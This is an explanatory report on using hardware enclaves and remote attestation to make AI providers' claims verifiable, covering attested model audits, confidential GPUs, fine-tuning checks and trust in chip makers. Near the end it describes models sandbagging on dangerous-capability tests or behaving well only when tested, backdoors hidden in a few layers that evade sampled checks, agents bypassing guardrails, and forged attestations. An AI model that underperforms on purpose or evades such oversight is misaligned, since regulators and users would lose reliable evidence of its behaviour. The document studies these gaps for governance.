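# Verifiable Transparency of AI Systems with Hardware Enclaves: Unsolved Problems and the Joint Work They Need

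## What an enclave proves and what verifiable transparency requires

A hardware enclave, also called a trusted execution environment (TEE), is a protected part of a computer that runs software in isolation from the rest of the machine and can send a remote party signed evidence of which software it is running. Intel, AMD and Arm build enclaves into their processor designs, and NVIDIA has added a version to its AI chips. Their main commercial use is privacy, as they are meant to stop the operator (whoever runs the machine) from reading what the enclave holds. The signed evidence could also help with AI oversight. It could let outsiders confirm what an AI provider runs, or that the model on its servers is the one that passed an audit, without showing them users' data or the model's weights (the numbers that training produces).

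At present, outsiders mostly have to take an AI provider's word for how its system behaves. Chatbot users can't tell from a reply whether the server kept a copy of their question, which model wrote the answer, or whether a safety filter ran. A regulator who can question the provider is not much better off. Providers can also break their promises without lying. *Private Cloud Compute*, Apple's 2024 post introducing its cloud service for AI requests from its phones and computers, gives two examples. A new version of a service might add routine logging that happens to capture user data, and outside researchers would have no way to detect it. Or an administrator trying to back up a live server during an outage might copy user data as well.

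Publishing the software does not fix this, because users also need evidence from the servers themselves that they run the published code. Researchers could read every line, find no logging, and still not know whether the servers run a modified copy. Apple's engineers said that in 2024, even when a service used only open-source software, users' devices had no widely deployed way to confirm that it ran the software its operator claimed.

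### The building blocks

A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string of fixed length, commonly 256 or 384 bits. Changing one letter of the file produces a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make two files with the same hash, so the hash works as a fingerprint of the file. A digital signature uses a pair of keys. The holder of the private key signs a message, and anyone with the public key can check that this private key was used to sign exactly that message. The check does not reveal who holds the private key or how many copies of it exist.

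Enclaves come in two main forms. Intel's SGX, on the market since 2015, protects a single program. Most versions gave programs only about 93.5 megabytes of protected memory, according to *Attestation Mechanisms for Trusted Execution Environments Demystified* (Ménétrey, Göttel and colleagues, 2022). A large language model needs far more. AMD's SEV-SNP and Intel's TDX protect a whole virtual machine, a software imitation of a computer with its own operating system. Ordinary programs can run unchanged inside this confidential virtual machine, which can also set up an encrypted link to a graphics chip that has its own protections.

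An enclave shares the machine's memory chips with everything else, so the processor encrypts the enclave's data there. *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025), from the French cybersecurity agency ANSSI, describes how the processor reads data from memory, decrypts it with a key specific to that workload, works on it unencrypted inside the chip, and encrypts the result before writing it back. An administrator who copies the memory gets only encrypted data, but can still see which addresses the enclave accesses and when. Many of the known attacks exploit leaks of this sort, which engineers call side channels.

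The measurement is a hash of the software and settings loaded into the enclave. Since a computer starts through a chain of programs, the measuring has to go in stages. Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, in *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, which sets out common terms for the internet's main standards body, give the example of read-only memory that measures the bootloader, which then measures the operating system's kernel. Each stage measures the next before that one starts. Many systems fold the results into a single register:

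new value = H(old value ‖ H(next stage))

Here H is the hash function and ‖ joins two strings. Software that starts late can add to the register but cannot restore an earlier value, so it cannot erase the record that it was loaded.

An attestation is a report that contains the measurement, plus details such as the processor model and firmware version, signed with a key that the chip protects. Ménétrey and colleagues describe the exchange on Intel SGX. Whoever checks the attestation, called the verifier, sends a nonce, which is a single-use random number. The enclave gathers its claims and adds its own public key. A special Intel enclave with access to the chip's private key then signs the bundle, and the verifier checks the signature. The nonce guards against replay of an old report, and the public key lets the verifier encrypt a message that only this enclave can decrypt.

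Anyone can generate a key and sign a report with it, so the verifier needs evidence that the key belongs to a real chip. The chip maker provides this by certifying the chip's key, usually in several steps. Its root key certifies an intermediate key, which certifies the next, and so on down to the chip's key. The verifier follows this certificate chain back to the root key, whose public half the maker has published. The maker is then the root of trust, the party on whose honesty and correctness the rest of the evidence depends. The trusted computing base is wider and includes all the hardware, firmware and software that must work correctly for the guarantee to hold.

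Customers can rent a confidential virtual machine without ever looking at an attestation. The Confidential Computing Consortium's industry guide *3 Degrees of Confidential Computing* (2026) calls this a useful start but says it does not yet meet the definition of confidential computing, because nothing stops data from reaching a misconfigured or compromised machine.

Users also need a list of acceptable measurements, because a measurement means nothing to them without one. A transparency log supplies this list. It is a public record that a company can add entries to, but nobody can change or remove an entry without detection. These logs usually use a Merkle tree, as Microsoft's log of software signatures does. The log's software hashes every entry, then repeatedly hashes the results in pairs until a single root hash remains, which the service signs. Changing any entry would change the root.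 To prove that a particular entry is in a log of a million, the service needs to provide only about 20 hashes (log₂ 1,000,000 ≈ 20), enough to recompute the path from that entry to the root.

*An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains* (Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, 2026) notes that transparency makes a dishonest company accountable for signing something bad but does not prevent it from doing so. With the log, a provider that wants to spy on its users first has to put the spying software, or at least its hash, on the public record.

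### One prompt, from phone to server

Suppose someone asks an iPhone to summarise a letter from her doctor, and the job is too big for the model on the phone. Private Cloud Compute handles it roughly like this:

1. A server starts. Its hardware accepts only code that Apple has signed and approved for that particular server, measures the code, and blocks any additions afterwards.
2. The server presents an attestation with its measurements and a public key. The private half stays in a separate security processor. Apple also issues a certificate for each server's keys, after a series of inspections at the factory and the data centre.
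3. The phone asks for a server. A load balancer, which receives no identifying information about the user, offers a small set of servers that are probably free.
4. The phone validates the certificates and compares the attested measurements with the software releases in Apple's transparency log. It drops any server that fails.
5. Only then does the phone encrypt the letter, in such a way that only the servers that passed can open it. The relay and the load balancer pass the package along without the keys to read it.
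6. A server decrypts the request, runs the model, returns the summary and deletes the letter.

The phone has to check the evidence before it encrypts the letter. If it sent the letter first and checked later, the user would learn from a bad result only that she had already lost her privacy. The check also depends on the program that performs it, which runs on the phone and which Apple wrote as well. Apple included this program's source code in the release that accompanied *Security research on Private Cloud Compute*.

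Apple's own servers are unusual because the whole locked-down server acts as the enclave, and Apple makes the chip, writes the software and runs the data centre. Elsewhere, different firms do these jobs. In June 2026, Apple announced in *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* that it would send some requests to Google's data centres, to run in confidential virtual machines on Intel processors with TDX and on NVIDIA graphics chips, under the same requirements as before.

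### What Apple meant by verifiable transparency

Verifiable transparency is the last of those five requirements. The first, stateless computation, means that the service uses personal data only to answer the request and keeps none of it afterwards. Enforceable guarantees are ones that technology upholds without relying on components whose behaviour nobody can predict, such as a load balancer during a debugging session. The ban on privileged runtime access means that Apple's own engineers cannot bypass the protections, even in an emergency. Non-targetability means that an attacker cannot target a chosen user without attempting a broad attack on the whole system, which people are more likely to notice.

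Verifiable transparency has two requirements. Security researchers must be able to verify the guarantees by inspecting the software, and to verify that the software in production is the software they inspected. Attestation and the log support the second requirement. The first takes people with access, skill and time, so no chip can meet it. Apple wrote the definition with privacy in mind, but it also applies to other guarantees. A regulator could replace "the provider keeps no data" with "the provider applies this safety filter to every answer", and the same two requirements would apply.

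This property is easy to confuse with confidentiality. *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* (Gloria Z, 2026) gives an example. A user runs a personal AI agent inside an enclave in Amazon's cloud and confirms by attestation that it is exactly her software. The agent sends her prompts over the internet to Anthropic's Claude. Anthropic therefore receives the prompts, even though Amazon learns nothing and the enclave works correctly. Only reading the software would have shown her where the prompts went. A service can also be transparent without being private, if the provider publishes code that stores every prompt forever and truthfully attests that it runs that code.

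Open source lets people read the code but doesn't show them that a machine is running it. A provider can show this without opening all its code. Apple does so by publishing the compiled software of every release and the source of only some parts.

An attestation can identify which model ran, down to the last bit of its weights, but it also does not explain why the model gave a particular answer. That question is the subject of interpretability research. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020), a report on how AI developers could back up their claims, puts interpretability under software and enclaves under hardware.

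ANSSI doubts that users can get verifiable transparency from a service someone else runs. The agency argues that when a cloud company sells a "confidential" database or key store, the provider still controls the service and the user can never meaningfully attest it, so she should treat it with the same caution as the ordinary version. That seems right when the provider publishes nothing to compare a measurement with. But it goes too far as a universal rule, because a public log and published software are meant to provide that comparison, though it is harder to say whether they provide enough.

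### Six premises

Suppose a tutoring service promises to delete pupils' essays once its model has marked them, and its published software does delete them. Each pupil's tablet demands an attestation before it sends anything, and every attestation carries a valid signature and a measurement that appears in the log. The school wants to conclude that the software outsiders inspected is the software that handles the essays, and that the essays go nowhere else. It can draw that conclusion from the valid signature only if six premises hold. If any one of them is false, the essays can end up in a database while every check on the tablet still passes.

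1. **The chip maker created and guarded the chip's keys honestly.** Otherwise someone with the maker's signing key can certify an ordinary server, which can then present any measurement at all.
2. **Nobody has extracted those keys or broken the isolation.** Otherwise a technician with access to the machine can read the essays out of the enclave, or take its key and forge reports elsewhere.
3. **The measurement covers everything that affects behaviour.** Otherwise deletion may hang on a setting that the hash leaves out, and the operator can switch it off.
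4. **The evidence concerns the machine the user is connected to, now.** Otherwise the operator can show the tablet a report from a genuine enclave while a different machine receives the essay.
5. **Outsiders can obtain and understand the measured software.** Otherwise the matching entry in the log may belong to a program that keeps copies, and nobody outside the company has been in a position to notice.
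6. **Nothing relevant happens outside the attested machines.** Otherwise the enclave may run just as published and pass each essay to a plagiarism checker on an ordinary server, which stores it.

These worries are realistic. The security firm Trail of Bits praised parts of Apple's design in *PCC* (2024) but judged the guarantees to users limited, because Apple effectively owns the attestation keys. As ANSSI points out, chip makers exclude physical attacks from what they promise to resist. The threat model also excludes a manufacturer that hands over its keys. The Confidential Computing Consortium concedes that measurements mostly describe the enclave at launch, so an attestation will not reveal a later break-in. Gloria Z points out that an operator can attest to one well-behaved virtual machine and start a second on the same hardware, with a different model and no monitoring. The two are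 isolated from each other, so the first cannot report on the second. This problem matters more to a regulator than to a school.

The conclusion needs all six premises, so a verifier who was 90% sure of each one, with independent doubts, would be only 0.9⁶ ≈ 53% sure of them all. At 99% each, the figure is about 94%. The doubts are not really independent, however. For example, a thief who steals a key that signs reports can put any measurement and any nonce in them, which defeats the checks on both what the software is and how fresh the report is. The numbers also depend on the adversary, and should be lower against a state that owns the data centre and has leverage over the chip maker than against a cloud company tempted to cut corners.

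Cryptography settles little of this. A nonce and a key inside the signed report help show that the evidence is fresh and comes from the right machine. The rest of the list depends on how the factory handles secrets, how skilled the attackers are, what engineers included in the hash, who may read the code and what else is in the building. Enclaves are still useful. ANSSI considers them too weak to stop a hostile administrator who mounts a targeted attack, but recommends enabling them as an extra layer of defence because they make several kinds of attack harder. A regulator who wants to treat an attestation as proof needs much more from an enclave than that.

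### How the idea entered AI governance

*Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, which grew out of an April 2019 workshop, argued that AI companies had adopted ethical principles that outsiders could not hold them to. It proposed that developers instead make verifiable claims, meaning falsifiable statements that people can support or undermine with evidence, and gave ten recommendations for making such claims easier to check. One was that industry and academia work together to develop security features for AI accelerators (chips specialised for AI work), or else agree on best practices for using secure hardware in machine learning.

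In 2020, enclaves existed only on general-purpose chips, while AI was moving to specialised ones, and each new chip design would need fresh investment in security. Demonstrations were also small. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* cites one in which training a modest image-recognition network inside a processor's enclave took 12.9 minutes per pass through the data instead of 12.3, and reached 90.8% accuracy instead of 92.4%. The report presents enclaves mainly as a way to protect data and models from theft, but a passage on cloud computing also suggests that they might assure customers that a provider was not secretly running a less powerful model than advertised.

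In March 2024, *Governing Through the Cloud* suggested that AI developers could use enclaves to prove certain properties of their work to their cloud company, or directly to a regulator, without revealing the rest. The paper acknowledged that such detailed checks were largely impossible at the time without looking at the developer's confidential code or data.

*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2025) turned the idea into a research agenda. One of its questions is how to verify that the deployed model is the version that was audited. The paper sketches an answer in which the developer loads the whole system (the model and the steps before and after it) into a cluster of enclaves, where an auditor examines it. The enclaves then issue a certificate of what the auditor examined, which goes into a public registry. Later, a user can request a certificate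 with each answer and compare it with the one in the registry. If the developer has changed any part of the system since the audit, the two will not match.

Reuel and colleagues list several obstacles, most of them not about chips. Developers may change their systems more often than auditors can audit them, so the deployed system might usually differ from the audited one. They judge that running every evaluation and every answer inside enclaves adds enough computation to limit the method to a few critical systems. Users would need verification to be as effortless as a browser's warning about an insecure website. It is also unclear how well the scheme would stop an auditor from stealing the weights.

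NVIDIA's H100 put an enclave on the AI accelerator itself, much as recommended in 2020, and *Attestable Audits* (2025) applied enclaves to safety benchmarks. But *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a survey of what regulators and treaty bodies could use, still classed attestation of AI workloads as needing research and development before it is good enough for governance.

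## Proving which model was tested and how it scored

Suppose a regulator requires a chatbot to pass a safety benchmark before the public may use it. The benchmark is a fixed set of test prompts with a rule for scoring the answers. The company won't give the auditor its model's weights because they could leak, and the auditor won't give the company the prompts because the company could train the model on them. Even after an honest test, the company could put a different model on its servers. *Attestable Audits* develops a protocol for this situation, following a sketch by Reuel and colleagues. The company sends the weights and the auditor sends the prompts to an enclave that neither can look into, and users later get evidence that the model answering them is the one that was tested.

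### Prepare, audit, use

Each step starts a fresh enclave from a public software image, and the enclave issues an attestation that includes its public key. Anyone sending the enclave a secret first checks the attestation, then encrypts the secret to that key.

The optional preparation step exists because an enclave may be too small for the full model. The provider uploads the encrypted model. The enclave decrypts it and makes a smaller copy by quantization, storing each weight with fewer bits. It then hashes both versions, signs an attestation containing the two hashes, and sends back the small copy, encrypted. The attestation goes into a transparency log as evidence that the small model came from the large one. *Attestable Audits* suggests that a provider could then have the small model audited and deploy the large one. The attestation is not enough evidence for this, because it shows only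 where the small model came from, and the two models can answer the same prompt differently.

For the audit, the provider uploads the encrypted model, and the auditor uploads encrypted test code and data that it agreed on with the regulator beforehand. The enclave runs the test in a sandbox, a restricted area from which neither the model nor the test code can interfere with the hashing and signing. The test code outputs a single aggregate result, such as 51.4% correct. If that result is short, a dishonest auditor has little room to leak the model's weights through it. The enclave publishes the result with an attestation meant to link it to the hashes of the model and the test, then shuts down.

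In the published pseudocode for this step, the attestation's signature covers the hashes of the model and the test but not the result. If someone implemented it exactly as written, an operator could replace the score as it leaves the enclave and the signature would still be valid. Adding the result to the signed data fixes the problem.

When the model goes into service, a new enclave downloads the earlier attestations and includes them in its own. The provider uploads the encrypted model once more. The enclave hashes it, and shuts down if the hash differs from the one in the earlier attestations. The user checks the enclave's attestation and sends an encrypted prompt. She receives an encrypted answer with a final attestation:

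signature over (measurement, H(model), prompt, answer, audit result)

She can keep this as a receipt. If the model gives her dangerous advice despite its good score, she can show a regulator exactly what she asked and what the audited model answered. But she cannot see the test, because the auditor shares it only with the regulator. She sees only a score and a hash, so she has to trust that the regulator approved a sensible test.

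### What the prototype cost

The prototype runs in AWS Nitro Enclaves, which are isolated virtual machines without a GPU (graphics chip) on servers rented from Amazon. The researchers used Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta with 8 billion parameters, quantized to 4 bits per weight. They gave it 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks. MMLU has multiple-choice questions on many subjects, XSum has news articles to summarize briefly, and ToxicChat has real messages from chatbot users, a few of which try to trick the model into breaking its rules. They repeated the tests without an enclave on the same number of processor cores, on a server of the same price, and on an NVIDIA L40S GPU with the unquantized model. Speed and price are given in tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

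| | Enclave, 4 cores | No enclave, 4 cores | No enclave, 8 cores | GPU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 3.54 | 202 |
| Price per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $3.01 | $0.12 |
| MMLU accuracy | 51.4% | 52.6% | 48.6% | 58.9% |
| Toxic replies | 2.4% | 2.0% | 1.7% | 2.6% |
| Summary similarity (0 to 1) | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.58 |

The enclave made no visible difference to the scores. With 500 questions, chance alone can move an accuracy of around 50% by about 4 points either way, and the gaps between the first three columns are within that range. The GPU did better on MMLU because it ran the model at higher precision and with different context settings. For toxicity, the enclave and the GPU differ by one reply, 12 out of 500 against 13.

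The paper's introduction gives the price as 2.2 times that of CPU inference (running the model on an ordinary processor) and 21.7 times that of GPU inference. The second figure is wrong for the enclave, as the paper's own prices show:

- enclave against plain processor: 5.80 / 2.61 ≈ 2.2
- plain processor against GPU: 2.61 / 0.12 ≈ 21.7
- enclave against GPU: 5.80 / 0.12 ≈ 48

The factor of 21.7 comes from working without a GPU. The enclave adds a further factor of 2.2, so its total overhead is about 48 times relative to the GPU.

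Very little of that comes from the protection itself. On four cores, the enclave ran only 10% slower than the same software outside it. The price doubled because the researchers had to rent a server twice as large to give the enclave its four cores. The rest comes from using a processor instead of a GPU. For an audit, the delay may matter more than the money. At these rates, a million-token test would cost $58 and take more than six days in the enclave, compared with $1.20 and 83 minutes on the GPU. This model is also far smaller than the ones regulators worry about most.

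### GPUs with confidential computing

NVIDIA's H100 and its successors remove most of this overhead, because the model can run on a protected GPU. *Attestable Audits* guessed that the overhead of a production version on such chips might be as small as fivefold. Measurements on newer chips suggest that the overhead would be much smaller.

Yin and Wang (2026), in *The Serialized Bridge*, found that NVIDIA's B300 multiplied matrices at 99.8% of its normal speed in confidential mode. This is in line with studies from 2024 and 2025, which found the previous generation within a few percent of normal. Yet language models running on the B300 produced 13 to 27% fewer tokens per second. The slowdown comes from transfers between the confidential virtual machine and the GPU, which queue to pass through an encrypted staging area. Software that runs language models usually makes many small transfers in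 parallel, since this adds almost no delay on an ordinary GPU. Switching off one scheduling option recovered 57% of the loss for one model.

Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, ran the same workloads with and without protection on one server with eight B200 chips. Protection reduced performance by about 1 to 3% with well-configured software and 30 to 40% with default settings. The larger loss comes from sending the GPU many separate commands. In one example, a popular program sends about 185 commands to produce the next token for each of eight simultaneous requests. Each command takes about 12 microseconds longer in confidential mode, which adds 2.3 milliseconds to a step that normally takes 4.5 and reduces output from 1,772 to 1,179 tokens per second. The remedy is to record the commands once and send them as a bundle,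 which in a synthetic test cut the time per step from 2.41 to 1.04 times normal.

Yin and Wang attribute the loss mainly to slow copying of small pieces of data and rule out the sending of commands as the cause on their machine, while Asad and Grunseid attribute it mainly to the commands. Both papers agree that computation on the GPU has nearly no overhead and that better software removes most of the loss. Both teams work for companies that sell confidential computing, and most of Yin and Wang's figures come from single runs. Even a 40% loss of throughput would multiply the price per token by only about 1.7, far less than 48.

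Performance loss during audits may be at the high end of the range, because a multiple-choice benchmark requires only a one-letter answer. In Asad and Grunseid's eight-GPU tests, the loss was about 14% for 256-token answers and about 1% for 2,048-token answers. Reading the prompt involves heavy encrypted traffic between the GPUs, and a long answer spreads that overhead over more tokens.

### Can an enclave hold a frontier model?

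The largest models need many GPUs at once, and protected GPUs can now run a model together within one server. Asad and Grunseid ran a model with 229 billion parameters across eight protected GPUs with a performance loss of about 3%, and also ran one with 397 billion. Each GPU had 183 gigabytes of usable memory, for a total of about 1.46 terabytes. A model with a trillion parameters takes up one terabyte at 8 bits per weight, which would leave some room for working data. Developers rarely publish the size of their best models, but a single server could hold a very large one for a test that needs only one running copy.

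The evidence is less complete for such a server than for a single GPU. A shared switch connects the eight chips, and the server owner's Fabric Manager program divides them into groups of one, two, four or eight. Yin and Wang got two-GPU groups fully working, with 510 gigabytes per second between the chips. They found that a customer can check attestations from the virtual machine and each GPU, but not which version of Fabric Manager set up her group or the routing tables that direct its traffic. The GPUs encrypt what they send each other, which should limit what a misrouted message reveals, but she still has to trust the switch.

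Confidential mode is harder to use across multiple servers. Large clusters rely on network cards that read GPU memory directly, which confidential mode blocks. The data instead has to travel from the GPU to its CPU, across the network to another CPU, and then to the other GPU. Asad and Grunseid did not measure how much time this takes. They found that training on eight GPUs in one server took 10 to 13% longer at 16-bit precision, but this is weak evidence about frontier training, which spans thousands of servers.

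NVIDIA says its newest design, the Vera Rubin NVL72, extends confidential computing to a whole rack of 72 GPUs and 36 processors. A rack that size should hold any model that developers are likely to deploy soon. Tech Edition's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin enters production for agentic AI factories* lists Microsoft Azure and CoreWeave among the cloud companies adopting NVIDIA's confidential computing. However, the account of rack-wide protection is NVIDIA's own description, not a measurement. The abstract of a June 2026 talk on NVIDIA's attestation at the CC Summit (2026) still described it as a challenge to attest dozens of GPUs, processors and switches as one trusted system.

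### Checking fine-tuning by sampling

Another way around the size limit is to run the large computation outside the enclave and use the enclave to check samples of it. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents AFTUNE, a system that does this for fine-tuning, the extra training that adapts a finished model to a particular use. A customer who pays an AI company to fine-tune a model on her data never sees the model's weights, so she would have trouble noticing if the company skipped half the training steps and charged her for all of them.

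With AFTUNE, the company trains on ordinary GPUs. The system divides the work into a grid of blocks, each covering a few neighbouring layers of the model for a few training steps. The company saves the numbers that enter and leave each block, hashes them, and sends the hashes to the customer. The customer picks blocks at random only after receiving the hashes. An enclave in the company's data centre then repeats the computation for those blocks and compares the results with the saved numbers, allowing for small rounding differences between machines. The customer learns whether the results match, but nothing about the weights.

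A checker can rely on hashes that the suspected company computes because each block's output is the next block's input, and the chain starts from the customer's own data and the hash of the original model, which the company published before the contract. The company cannot change either of these later. If it invents a number anywhere in the chain, some block no longer follows from its neighbours, and checking that block exposes the mismatch.

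The customer's chance of catching the company depends on how many blocks the cheating touches. If it touches k blocks and she checks a fraction π of them all,

P(detection) ≈ 1 − (1 − π)ᵏ

In tests with Llama-3.1-8B, AFTUNE made training 21% slower and produced 146 gigabytes of records for 2,048 training examples. A customer who checked only 5% of the blocks had an 87% chance of catching a company that skipped a quarter of the steps. Small, targeted changes are much harder to catch. Altering a tenth of the parameters at a single step may affect only one block, and the customer would then have to check half of all blocks for a 50% chance of finding it. This is a serious weakness because an attacker can plant a backdoor (hidden behaviour that a particular phrase sets off) by changing only a few layers.

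She could instead check every block. Training on the 2,048 examples took 76 seconds and produced 128 blocks. The enclave needed about 48 seconds to check each one, so a full check would take 1.7 hours on one enclave, or less if many enclaves shared the work. AFTUNE can also check individual answers from a finished model, but only if the model computes with 32-bit numbers. At the 16-bit precision common in practice, rounding differences are large enough to hide deliberate manipulation.

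### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof would remove the need for a trusted chip. It is a cryptographic method that lets someone who has run a computation convince others that the result is correct without revealing the secret inputs, such as a model's weights. Anyone can check the proof with mathematics alone. If such proofs required little computation, a verifier would no longer have to rely on the chip maker being honest or the chip's keys being safe.

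These proofs still require a great deal of computation for language models. Jin and colleagues put the overhead of leading systems at thousands of times the original computation, and cite up to 15 minutes for one token from a model with 13 billion parameters. The 500 news summaries in the *Attestable Audits* prototype had a median length of 38 tokens. If every token needed its own proof at that rate, proving the summaries would take more than six months, while the enclave generated 1.84 tokens per second. Bicakci (2026), in *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model*, also judges the method computationally prohibitive for models with tens of billions of parameters, and expects it to become useful only in the medium to long term.

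Zero-knowledge proofs and enclaves also differ in what they keep secret. Whoever creates the proof has to run the model on the actual input, so either the company sees the auditor's secret test prompts or the auditor gets the company's weights. An enclave can keep both secret. This advantage disappears for a public benchmark, and a zero-knowledge proof would then be the stronger evidence if someone had enough compute to produce it.

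### From an attested score to a safe model

People can easily read too much into an attested audit. Hardware can support the claim that certain code ran and, if that code computes the score properly, the claim that a certain model got a certain score. It cannot support the claim that the model is safe, which depends on whether the test was any good.

Bicakci makes a similar distinction for a public agency that uses a language model to help score grant proposals. In his design, an enclave signs a record that links a proposal to the model, the scoring rules and the evaluation. A rejected applicant, or an appeals board acting for her, could use the record to confirm that the declared model applied the declared rules to her unaltered proposal. The record would not show that the evaluation was fair or scientifically sound.

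An attested score can still be inaccurate or selectively reported. In the prototype, a small language model decided which of Llama's replies were toxic, so the attested score of 2.4% includes that model's mistakes. A company could also repeat a test and publish only its best result, which might improve its score by a few points on a 500-question benchmark. The auditor would notice, because it has to encrypt the test again for each new enclave, but a user who sees only the published result would not know unless the auditor reports every attempt.

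*Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) shows that a valid proof does not guarantee safety. A guardrail is a program that checks what an AI system reads, writes or does and blocks what it judges unsafe. In the paper's design, an enclave measures an open-source guardrail and then loads the developer's private agent, which can act only through the guardrail. Each answer comes with an attestation that the guardrail ran. When the researchers altered the guardrail's code, the attestation or the answer, verification failed every time, as intended. The design made generating a response 25 to 38% slower.

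The guardrail was much less reliable than the proof that it ran. Llama Guard 3, Meta's open model for detecting unsafe content, caught 54% of the unsafe examples. The other 46% would have reached the user with a valid attestation. Publishing the guardrail also lets dishonest developers test tricks on their own copy until they find one it misses. An agent that can run commands inside the enclave might bypass the guardrail altogether, so the researchers recommend that developers load only prompts and no executable code. In these experiments, Llama Guard ran on an outside company's servers, so the attestation covered the program that called the model but not the model itself. The researchers warn against advertising proof of guardrail as proof of safety.

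A further problem with benchmarks is that a model may notice it is being tested. Recent models sometimes state that they suspect a test. This doesn't show that they behave differently as a result, but *Attestable Audits* already lists deliberate underperformance by models among the ways an audit can go wrong. Underperforming could let a model pass a test for dangerous abilities, such as helping with cyberattacks, because a low score is the passing score.

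An enclave doesn't help catch a model that behaves well only during tests. Comparing hashes can reveal that a company swapped the model after the audit, but this model has the same weights, and therefore the same hash, during the audit and in deployment. Keeping the prompts secret stops the company from training on them, but the model may still recognise the style of a test. The users' receipts could help because they record how the model behaves in ordinary conversations. But people are more likely to send a regulator the answers that upset them than a fair sample, and they will not report harmful answers that they were glad to get.

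## Trusting the company that made the chip

An attested audit depends entirely on the first of the six premises, that the chip maker created and guarded the chip's keys honestly. Anyone who got a false key certified could publish any score for any model, or persuade a company to send its weights to an ordinary server.

### How a chip gets its key

Chip makers give each processor a secret by burning fuses, tiny links that permanently record a bit. *AMD SEV-SNP* (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026) explains that an AMD chip makes its signing key by running this secret and its firmware version numbers through a one-way function. A firmware update gives the chip a new key, and someone who stole the old key could not work out the new one from it. AMD keeps its root key in hardware security modules, devices built to use a key without releasing it. The root key certifies one key per processor family,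 which certifies the keys of individual chips.

Intel gives each processor two secrets. One is the root provisioning key. According to Morphisms' *Key Derivation*, a page of software documentation, a secure offline facility generates this key at random, and Intel keeps a copy in a database. Sharemind's *Intel SGX® Remote Attestation* explains that Intel needs the copy for attestation because the chip's signing key derives from it. The other secret, the root seal key, protects data that an enclave saves to disk. Intel says it removes all traces of the root seal key after burning it into the chip. If these accounts are right, Intel could impersonate its chips but could not decrypt what their enclaves have saved. Outsiders cannot confirm the deletion, and heise online's *Intel encryption technology SGX* notes that Intel no longer publishes documentation on the root provisioning key.

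The processors in a multi-processor server need a shared key, which they generate when the server is first assembled and send, encrypted, to a registration service. According to Intel, the service checks that each processor has a certificate in Intel's database, computes the public half of the server's signing key, and certifies it. The service presumably has the information to compute the private half too. Slides from Intel (2024) show that its confidential virtual machines rely on the same certificates.

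NVIDIA's GPUs also carry a fused identity key. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025) traces a chain of five certificates from the key that signs a GPU's reports up to NVIDIA's root. A language model on a protected GPU usually depends on two companies, the maker of the processor and the maker of the GPU.

### Forging an attestation without a chip

An attacker who can use the maker's certifying keys could forge an attestation on a laptop. She generates a key pair and certifies it as the key of a genuine processor. She copies the measurement of the honest software from the public log into a report, adds the nonce the user has just sent and a public key of her own, and signs the report. Every check on the user's phone passes, so the phone encrypts the prompt to her public key and she can read it.

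She never needed a real chip's secret, so a maker could still do this even if it erased every secret after burning it into the chip. A copy of a real chip's secret would also work. *TEE Anchor* (2026) describes the general case, in which the maker knows the signing key or the secret behind it and vouches for the key on that basis.

According to *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a chip manufacturer colluding with a spy agency could add a fake enclave to a network, perhaps unnoticed, but the two could not necessarily decrypt the contents of a genuine enclave that is already running. For an AI service, a fake server would be enough to let them read every conversation that users start on it.

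A list of known hardware makes forgery harder. Apple keeps an append-only ledger of all the Google Cloud machines in its service. If verifiers reject machines that aren't on the list, a forger has to add an invented machine to it or copy the identity of a listed one. AMD lets cloud companies avoid this kind of check. Its certificates normally identify the individual chip, but some providers dislike this, so AMD also offers them a key whose certificate has no chip number. Asad and colleagues consider both kinds of key equally good evidence of genuine AMD hardware. That is true as long as AMD is honest, but a verifier needs the chip number to catch a dishonest certificate.

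### What an outsider can check

Trusting the maker means trusting its design, its factory and its handling of keys. The design is the easiest of these for outsiders to check, though they still can't check it well. They can attack finished chips to look for mistakes, and sometimes they find serious ones. *Crypto x AI* describes the ÆPIC Leak, in which an error in a processor's microcode (its lowest layer of software) left old data where other software could read it. Attackers could use it to extract secrets and forge attestations. But failing to find a flaw in a closed design is only weak evidence that it has none, especially if someone may have hidden one on purpose.

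A buyer with a chip's complete design still could not confirm that the factory followed it. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, know of no way to image the tens of billions of transistors in an advanced chip without destroying it, or to prove that two chips are identical. Confirming that one chip matches the design therefore doesn't show that another does.

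Keys are even harder to check, because copying one changes nothing on the chip. Specifications such as AMD's *Versioned Loaded Endorsement Key (VLEK) Certificate Definition* (2023) describe how a certificate system is supposed to work. An auditor could also watch the maker generate its root key, but could not confirm that no copy existed elsewhere. Gloria Z points out that everyone else would then have to trust the auditor.

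### Open chip designs

Several projects publish the designs of security chips so that anyone can review them. OpenTitan, which Google and its partners developed over seven years, is a small separate chip that checks a device's software as it starts. In March 2026, Google announced in *OpenTitan shipping in production* (2026) that Chromebooks with the chip were on sale and that it would deploy the chip in its data centres later that year. Google Cloud's *Titanium hardware security architecture at Google* now lists OpenTitan among the open-source projects behind its Titan security chips.

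Publishing the design helps outsiders test the chip as well as read how it works. *Laboratory Security Evaluation of the OpenTitan Silicon Root of Trust* describes how engineers at Fraunhofer AISEC, a German institute, attacked OpenTitan's production silicon with lasers and searched for leaks through side channels. The project publishes its catalogue of tests, so other laboratories can repeat and extend the work. Repeating the work is useful because the institute worked with Google and lowRISC, the non-profit that maintains OpenTitan, and its public account doesn't list the individual weaknesses it found.

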